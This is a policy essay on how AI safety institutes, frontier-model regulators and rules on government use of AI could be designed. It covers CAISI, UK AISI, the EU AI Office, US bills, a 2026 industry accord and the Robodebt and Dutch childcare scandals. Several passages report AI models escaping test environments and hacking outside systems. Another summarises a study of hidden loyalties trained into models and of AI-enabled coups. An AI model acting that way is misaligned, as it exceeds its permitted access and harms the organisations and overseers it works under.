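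Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has legal powers, yet UK AISI has more influence, according to Transformer. UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, their safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because some of its findings could be classified and developers can choose what to put in these documents. Still, the difference between the institutes can't come from legal powers. It seems more likely to come from UK AISI's funding and access to the prime minister.

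The American case also shows how easily a government can weaken an adviser. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November CAISI had no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings the industry disliked, while others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

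Congress could give CAISI some protection without making it a regulator. In June the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and leave its work much the same. It would also make CAISI harder to abolish, but that wouldn't help much if the White House could still stop it from publishing. Because information is CAISI's only tool, a legal right to publish may matter more than a larger budget.

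### CAISI's memorandum with the General Services Administration

CAISI's main work on the government's own use of AI comes from its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA runs USAi, a platform on which federal employees can try out and use generative AI models. USAi launched with an evaluation suite meant to help agencies measure performance and compare systems before adopting one. In March 2026 CAISI signed the agreement, a memorandum of understanding, to help improve this testing.

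In the first part of the work, CAISI will help GSA choose benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models, and interpret the scores. This takes some skill, because a model that does well on a law exam might still misread a payslip.

GSA also says that CAISI will help it conduct hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". Neither agency has described such a test in detail. In a benefits office, testers might give caseworkers several hundred closed files in which the right answer is known. Half of the caseworkers would use the model, and the testers would compare the two groups' mistakes. They could also see how often caseworkers agreed when the model wrongly flagged a file, which no test of the model alone could show.

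The two agencies also plan to write guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use to assess AI tools themselves. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) also describes plans for tools that measure how well a system performs once an agency is using it. These would be useful in the benefits case, because old income records might cause few problems in a trial but many a year later.

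Neither announcement mentions a power to block a purchase. CAISI can't make an agency run the tests, act on the results or publish them. An agency could learn that a model is bad at the job and buy it anyway. GSA describes the goal as helping agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence", so GSA isn't a neutral judge of whether they should adopt it. When a reporter asked GSA how it would score models and whether it would publish the assessments, a spokesman didn't respond (FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

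The agreement is also narrower than it sounds. USAi is a platform for generative AI, such as chatbots that draft and summarise text. If an agency bought a specialised fraud-detection model directly from a company, the tests on USAi wouldn't cover it, though the agency could still choose to use the checklists.

The memorandum has produced few visible results so far. By early December, NIST's updates listed the signing but no guideline, checklist or trial from it. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). But DualChem came from Scale's own partnership with CAISI, not from the memorandum, and chemistry has little to do with benefits decisions.

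GSA may have done more testing than it has announced. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA started charging agencies for USAi in September. The next month, an official said that GSA would handle all acquisition and testing issues for agencies that used the platform, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026). If GSA does this well, a small agency could get much better testing than it could manage alone, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does without published results.

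### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The best-known attack on the adviser model came in May 2024, when UK AISI was six months old. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), an essay by Davies, Strait and Birtwistle, argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to show whether AI was safe. The essay drew on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published the full study, *Under the radar?* (2024), in July.

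Their first complaint was that companies were withholding access. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised to let UK AISI test their latest models before release. According to press reports cited in the essay, three of the four major developers had failed to do so. When UK AISI did get access, it could usually only send prompts to the model and read the answers. It couldn't look at the training data, so it had trouble telling what else the model might be able to do, or whether the developer could have prevented a problem earlier.

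The second complaint was that tests of a model are weak evidence of how a product behaves in use. Developers can game the tests by training a model on the questions or by choosing the tests that suit it. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that UK AISI keeps some details of its methods secret to prevent this. Secrecy also makes the methods harder for outsiders to check. A small change to a product can also override a model's safety features, so a company might give an institute one version and sell the public another that behaves quite differently.

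Even an honest test of the right version would miss some risks, because an AI system's safety depends on where people use it and how they respond to it. A regulator testing a drug or an aircraft engine has a fairly good idea of how people will use it, but a general-purpose model might end up in a homework app or a benefits office. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that existing tests were particularly bad at detecting harm to minorities.

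The final complaint was that UK AISI couldn't block a release or demand further tests and safeguards before it. The essay compares this to a drug trial in which the drug company sets the standards and the regulator can't refuse approval, and concludes that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

The essay therefore proposed that Parliament give UK AISI and other regulators the power to demand access to models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe models and products. It predicted that effective regulation would cost more than £100 million a year, perhaps funded by a levy on industry. It also recommended that UK AISI work with regulators to test products in particular settings. For example, UK AISI could study tools that the government was piloting, such as Redbox, which civil servants used to summarise and search documents. Researchers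 would look at the tool's effects on its users as well as its errors, because an official who trusts the summaries may stop reading the originals, and even a rare mistake could then affect a minister's decision.

The complaint about access has since become much weaker. UK AISI now says it gets leading models before release, and CAISI has agreements with five major developers, some of which provide models without their usual safeguards. But access is still voluntary, and neither institute says it routinely sees training data.

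Testing can be useful even without the power to block a release. UK AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable without that power, and a developer that knows about a weakness can at least try to fix it. But if a developer doesn't want to fix a weakness, testing is pointless unless the institute can block the release.

The gap between a model and its use has changed least. CAISI's planned tests in federal workflows are close to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted for Redbox, but the results aren't public. In Britain, Wallich says some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, and that evaluations tend to lag behind. In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that AI governance still often relied on organisations' own assessments and voluntary disclosures (Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI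 governance* (2026)). It also found limited evidence that current methods of checking AI in the public sector work.

Facial recognition shows how this gap can harm someone. Brookings cites NIST's facial recognition tests as a model for voluntary AI testing. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST publishes how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and races. In December 2019 NIST reported that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The following month, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after facial recognition software picked out his old driving licence photo. NIST's tests were excellent and public, but publishing them didn't make the police check the match properly. In 2024, as part of a settlement with Williams, Detroit banned arrests based on facial recognition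 alone.

This example should also worry people who want an institute to have power over developers. The power to keep bad algorithms off the market might have helped Williams. But even a very accurate algorithm will sometimes pick the wrong person out of millions of photos, and the police were responsible for checking the match.

### Whether advice can bind indirectly

Defenders of a purely advisory institute can reply that advice often becomes binding when another body adopts it. The institute works out how to test an AI model, and then a government buyer puts the test in a contract or a regulator puts it in a rule. The institute can stay on good terms with everyone because the buyer or regulator imposes any penalties.

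The contract route now exists in the United States, at least on paper. In March 2026 GSA was circulating a draft clause for AI contracts that would let the government test a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness and safety, among other things. At the end of September it issued a clause that agencies could use immediately, before the formal process for a permanent rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

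If GSA used CAISI's tests under such a clause, any company that wanted federal business would have to take the tests seriously. This could be a strong incentive, because most of the big American developers want to sell to the government. But GSA didn't mention the clause when it announced its partnership with CAISI, and the draft left it to "the Government" to decide what else to test for. CAISI's advice would bind a supplier only if GSA or another agency chose to use it and still insisted on it when a popular product failed.

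A contract also binds the wrong party for some purposes. The welfare ministry could require its supplier to deliver a model that wrongly flags no more than one honest claimant in a hundred, and refuse to pay if the model did worse. But the supplier can't make the ministry update its income records or open a file before it stops a payment. Procurement can therefore turn advice into a rule for developers much more easily than into a rule for the agencies that buy from them.

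The regulatory route has a better record. Trump, for example, made NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework compulsory for federal agencies, and Transformer reports that UK AISI's work feeds into regulatory regimes in Britain. The route works best in areas such as medicine and banking, where a regulator already has the power to act and mainly lacks expertise. The United States has no federal regulator of frontier developers that could adopt CAISI's advice, so this route is mostly unavailable for them until Congress creates one.

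OMB already requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, but largely lets them choose how. It could require them to use CAISI's methods, including trials with real caseworkers, and to publish the results. OMB would then be the regulator, and CAISI would still be an adviser. CAISI would first have to finish the guidelines it promised in March.

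## The view that an institute should regulate private developers

People who want an institute to regulate AI companies mostly worry about disasters. A model that helps someone make a pathogen, or that breaks into other people's computers without being told to, could do enormous damage before any ministry has bought it, so these people want the state to check models at the companies that make them.

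Supporters of this view argue that the most serious risks arise when a company trains or releases a model, and that only a few companies do this at the frontier. They say that everyone who uses a model has to accept its developer's choices, and that the institute is the only public body with the skills to check them. They also argue that public agencies already answer to courts, auditors and legislatures, while developers face no comparable oversight.

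### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that serious hazards can arise before anyone buys a model. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents too. No ministry or other customer was using the models in these tests, so rules for customers couldn't have prevented the break-ins.

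Few companies work at the frontier. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with the most advanced models. By contrast, federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their inventories for 2024. A small team of inspectors could get to know three companies well. But it couldn't inspect a laboratory in China, and it could do little about a foreign model whose weights anyone can download.

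Organizations that use a general-purpose model inherit its developer's choices. A welfare ministry can't see how a company trained the model and usually can't retrain it. If the model has a hidden flaw, so do the hospital and bank systems that use it, and the developer can fix the flaw for all of them at once.

The claim about skills is weaker. UK AISI has skilled testers, but the US Energy Department has weapons scientists, and private organisations also evaluate frontier models. A regulator would need people like the institute's testers, but it could borrow them and leave the institute as an adviser.

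### Designs for a regulator of developers

The most sweeping design is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, would take the American institute out of the Commerce Department and make it an independent agency. A panel of commissioners from both parties would run it, much as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate them for staggered terms and the Senate would confirm them. Fees from the companies could pay for the agency, which would issue three kinds of licence:

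- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, for which the developer would have to submit plans for limiting risks and shutting the model down;
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that run at more than 10¹⁷ calculations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are;
- an application licence for developers who build a product on a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose and sector.

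A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or application.

These thresholds are lower than they look. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ calculations a second would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach the 10²⁵ threshold for training a model. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, can reach that speed, so some universities would need a licence. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the training threshold by June 2025. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, although developers routinely use their models to write code and training data for the next ones.

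ControlAI is less sure about where the regulator should sit. In a footnote, it accepts that Congress could leave the institute in the Commerce Department, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body. It advises against putting the institute in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal restrictions on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for the institute to work with American companies.

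Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the job of regulating developers to the Energy Department. Their bill, which Hawley introduced in September 2025, would require the department to set up mandatory reviews of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has supercomputers and many staff cleared to handle secrets.

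As introduced, the bill covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part in the programme would owe at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part and got a terrible result could apparently still release the model, unless Congress later passed the permanent rules that the bill asks the department to recommend.

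Newer bills would close this gap. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before each release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

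The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to making the institute a regulator. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That would be a huge change for such a small body. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills but worry that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

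### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office already has many of the powers that these bills would create. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and give companies that build on it the information they need. If the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the law presumes that it poses a "systemic risk". The developer then also has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

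The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents and information. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The European Commission, of which the Office is part, can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

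Four months is too short to judge how well these powers work, but there is some early evidence on whether companies stop cooperating with a tester that can fine them. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most of the big developers evidently preferred to cooperate, though signing a code is much easier than volunteering an awkward test result. They may have signed because they knew that the fines were coming.

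### Where the law stands in December 2026

In the United States, only states have passed laws written specifically for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and protects employees who report dangers. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

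New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general will take violators to court. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first for a state.

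Neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. No state has a technical body on the scale of UK AISI, so officials will depend heavily on what developers and auditors tell them.

Congress has yet to pass anything similar. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could have blocked a model it judged unsafe, and the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, Stan reported. By the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner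 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could veto a new bill.

Britain has moved more slowly than its government promised. Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto that offered binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Ministers never introduced that bill. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill again in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester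 Compact" on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks.

Burnham's order of work has some merit, because most frontier developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could launch its products late in Britain or not at all. But the G20 includes both the United States and China and could take years to agree on anything precise. Meanwhile, Parliament could give UK AISI a legal right to test models before release, which would mostly require companies to do what they already say they do.

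### The case for cooperation

The Trump administration has chosen promises over a statute. On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The executive order that Trump signed the same day concerns only the term the government uses for AI.

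The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, during training and after release, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes any problems.

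A company that breaks the accord faces no official penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. In December the companies and a White House task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31 and deal with control standards and board reviews in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also face no penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

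Speed is the best argument for this approach. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after Congress passed it, and Congress may never pass it. Voluntary commitments are also easier to change than laws. A threshold that seemed to cover only a few dangerous models when a legislator chose it may cover dozens by the time the law takes effect, as happened with the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations.

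Trump is also worried about losing to China. In May he said that an earlier version of his June order would get in the way of America's lead, and officials reportedly dropped an idea for mandatory reviews. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Licensing could hurt small companies in particular, because they can't afford a department to deal with regulators as Google can. An agency funded by fees from a few giant developers might also become too sympathetic to them.

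Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises is discouraging. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored them on their public disclosures, and the average company got only about half of the available points. Some may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders could not check. Internal safety teams are also of little use if executives can ignore them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

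The outside auditors also have a conflict of interest, since the companies will choose and pay them. American accounting had the same problem before Enron collapsed, and Enron's auditor had approved its misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them, although companies still pay for their own audits. CAISI could play a similar role for AI by setting the tests, repeating a sample of them and banning auditors who did poor work. CAISI would need far fewer staff for this than for testing every model itself, but it would need a statute.

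A company that broke its promise could still face legal action. If a developer put the accord's controls into the framework it publishes in California and then ignored them, the state's attorney general could sue. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives its customers. But a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably avoid both kinds of action.

The accord's signatories disagree about whether it is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the accord's text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. The administration hasn't always relied on cooperation. It used export controls against Anthropic in June, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. If they are right, the companies are already subject to a kind of licensing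 that has no published criteria or clear right of appeal.

### What regulating developers would do for a benefits claimant

The American frontier laws and bills would have little effect in the benefits case. A model that only sorts claims into suspicious and unsuspicious needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier model, so it would fall far below the thresholds. ControlAI's application licence might cover a fraud tool built on a larger licensed model, but the tool's developer would mainly have to declare its purpose.

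Even if a regulator covered the fraud model, tested it thoroughly and found it sound, the ministry could still misuse it. The model might give each claim a score from 0 to 100 and work well if officials investigate only claims above 90. If the ministry used the same model to stop payments on all claims scoring 60 or more, it would punish many more honest people. The regulator's certificate might even make things worse, because officials would trust the flags more.

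It is also hard to judge whether a model is sound without knowing how an agency will use it. Imagine two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 fraudsters in the first group and 20 in the second. The model catches 80% of the fraudsters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group are guilty. It treats the groups equally by those two measures, but it flags 80 of the 900 honest people in the first group, or 8.9%, and only 16 of the 980 in the second, or 1.6%. An honest person in the first group is therefore more than five times as likely to lose her payments.

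Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, note that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. They mention COMPAS, software that judges across the United States have used when sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Critics showed that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and its maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims were true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending, but they relied on conflicting definitions of fairness. A regulator of developers can make a company publish all the error rates, but deciding which errors a court or a benefits office should tolerate is still a matter of public policy.

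Curl and Rozenshtein argue that rules work better the more precisely policymakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For a model that can help design a pathogen, that actor is surely the developer, since thousands of deployers can't each be expected to find and remove the danger. When a payment is stopped because of a flag nobody checked, that actor is the ministry, which could have prevented the harm just by reading the file. The facial recognition company Clearview AI is a mixed case. It agreed to a $50 million settlement over how it had collected people's photos, but American police had run nearly a million searches with its software by 2023, and officers decided how to use the matches.

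Supporters of regulating developers can reply that courts, auditors and legislatures already hold ministries to account. This is partly true, but a claimant usually reaches a court after her payments have stopped, and OMB largely trusts American agencies to judge their own compliance. Regulators could also require developers to do more to prevent misuse, such as writing clear instructions and keeping records of how people use a product, though a ministry could still ignore the instructions.

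The EU's AI Act regulates public bodies' use of AI as well as developers. It treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk and requires public bodies to assess how these systems would affect people's fundamental rights before using them. National authorities, rather than the AI Office, mostly enforce these rules. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. It did not propose delaying the AI Office's power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

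## The view that the government's own use should be regulated first

Some people at civil liberties groups and free-market think tanks, and some researchers who study how democracies might collapse, worry more about AI controlled by a government than AI controlled by a company. These groups rarely campaign together and their reasons differ, but their arguments all start from the state's power to force people to do things.

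### Coercion and the lack of an exit

The state can jail, deport or tax a person, or stop the payments she lives on, while a company can usually only refuse to serve her. *Public Power and Private Code* (2025), published on the Journal of Law and Public Policy Blog, gives the example of an AI tool that denies a person housing benefits. She may lose her home, whereas a bad product recommendation from a shop does her almost no harm.

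*5 Ways Public-Sector Services are not the same as Private-Sector ones*, which grew out of notes for evidence to a British parliamentary committee, points out that people choose most of the private digital services they use, but nearly everybody has to use the public ones. A bank with a bad chatbot loses customers, but a welfare ministry doesn't lose any when its fraud model is bad, and its accounts may even show a saving.

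The people least able to avoid the government's use of AI are often poor. According to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, AI shapes decisions about the nearly 14 million Americans who receive disability benefits through the Social Security Administration. Officials also use it to look for fraud in food assistance and to predict which parents will neglect their children.

Private AI can be hard to avoid too. A tenant doesn't choose the company that scores her rental application. But she can apply to another landlord, who may use a different company or none, whereas she can only get her disability benefit from the government.

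The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worries most about surveillance. Its analyst Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee that most people used to be protected because following even one person took a lot of work. An AI model can now combine someone's web browsing, social media posts and phone location, and infer that he attends a particular mosque, even if no officer had grounds to suspect him of a crime. Hamadanchy told Congress that the government buys huge amounts of such data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and that administrations of both parties have abused their surveillance powers. EFF reported that when Guariglia was asked about this at the June hearing, he replied that the question was "how do we rein in the agencies that would unleash AI".

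These groups mostly want rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. When the Trump administration was rewriting OMB's rules in March 2025, a coalition led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2025) asked it to keep the public inventories of AI uses and the minimum safeguards. OMB kept versions of both. In Britain, *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott 2026) proposes going further. Public bodies would have to assess a system's effects on human rights before using it, report incidents, and get authorisation for each particular use. Permission for the riskiest systems would expire after a set time.

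In the benefits case, the ministry might get permission to use its fraud model to choose which files an official should open. It would need new permission to let the model stop payments. The expiry date would also shift the burden of proof from the claimant, who now has to show that the system harmed her, to the ministry, which would have to show every few years that the system should stay in use.

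### The free-market version

Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wants less regulation of companies and much more of the government. In the spring of 2024 he published a model bill, "An AI Bill of Rights", in Forbes. The bill, which he explains in the institute's *This model AI legislation would regulate government instead of the private sector*, would limit what agencies may do with AI, protect people's privacy and civil liberties from the government, and ban federal funding of private AI projects. In *Careful*, an earlier article for the institute, he wrote that the first job was "to discipline AI's would-be regulators".

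When Crews proposed the bill, most federal uses of AI were still only planned. He cited a GAO report that found about 1,200 current and planned uses at 20 agencies, of which only about 200 were in operation (Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Model Legislation On Artificial Intelligence To Regulate Government, Not Big Tech* (2024)). There is now more evidence for the argument. A February column on RealClearWire (2026) warned readers of both parties that the immigration enforcement agency's budget had tripled to nearly $30 billion in 2025, with much of the money going to surveillance technology, and that Homeland Security and affiliated agencies were testing or using more than 100 AI systems.

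Crews thinks government misuse is arguably more urgent than private misuse because companies already face liability and lawsuits. He is largely right about everyday harms, since American agencies rarely have to pay damages for a bad decision. But the argument fails for catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, because most of the victims would be dead and no company could pay for the harm.

Crews is also an awkward ally for anyone who wants to give an AI safety institute power over ministries. He objects to public-private partnerships in AI, and CAISI spends much of its time on agreements with developers. He would probably rather Congress ban some government uses than create another federal regulator to supervise them.

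### Officials who can say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, raises a more dramatic fear, that AI could replace the many people whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Officials have to process arrests and collect taxes, and soldiers have to follow orders. They might refuse a plainly illegal demand, but a ruler wouldn't need to ask them if AI could do their jobs.

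Such refusals do happen. In 1972 President Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people connected with Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the Treasury Secretary, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. An AI system built to follow any White House instruction would have started the investigations.

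Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most powerful models for itself.

Rules on government use could greatly reduce the risk from openly loyal systems. The state could require its AI to refuse illegal orders, bar any official from changing its instructions alone, and give legislators access to the logs. But hidden loyalties and hoarded models start with the developer. A ministry that buys a model with a hidden loyalty is very unlikely to notice it, and the few people who might detect it work at bodies like UK AISI or for the developers. The fear of coups is therefore a good reason to regulate how governments use AI, but not a good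 reason to delay regulating developers.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real example of the harm that the civil liberties groups have in mind. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated process to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. The judge who approved a settlement with the victims, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked:

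- The system took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period, to get an assumed income for each fortnight.
- It compared this figure with the income that the person had reported when she claimed benefits.
- If the two didn't match, she had to explain the difference.
- If she couldn't, the department decided that she owed it money. It could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

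The mistake was to spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. The system divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns, the system would calculate that she had received A$500 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She would get a bill for A$6,500 although she owed nothing.

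The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,000 each, and collected A$751 million of it. Some of those people went deep into debt or went without food, and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

Officials had been warned. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the department to consider what people had actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. It was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using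 it. By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but it ran for almost three more years.

Lawsuits ended it. BTW Media reports that in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government accepted that it couldn't lawfully establish a debt just by averaging tax data. In November 2019 it announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis alone. Lawyers filed a class action that month, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging.

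The victims got about A$112 million in a first settlement. Then a royal commission published thousands of documents, which lawyers used to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million. Many people will get a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings ministers had hoped for.

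### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands used a more sophisticated system. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and from 2013 it used a model to score applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. The model learned from past cases, and one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores. But as Amnesty International complained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official didn't know why the model had given an application a high score, so it was hard to tell whether the suspicion made sense.

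The penalties were far out of proportion to the mistakes. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid a small part of the childcare bill herself might have to repay the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. If the authority decided she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it also refused her a normal repayment plan. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 and offered each of them at least €30,000.

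The model was not the only cause of this. Investigators suspected the best-known group of victims, a few hundred parents, because they distrusted the parents' childminding agency. The authority stopped these parents' payments before looking for evidence. Judges also upheld the harsh repayment rule for years.

Stopping this took many people. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents who used her husband's agency. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents, and journalists at Trouw and RTL published what they found. The tax authority stopped using nationality in the model in 2018, and the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing repayment rule in 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The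 government resigned the next month, and the data protection authority later imposed fines.

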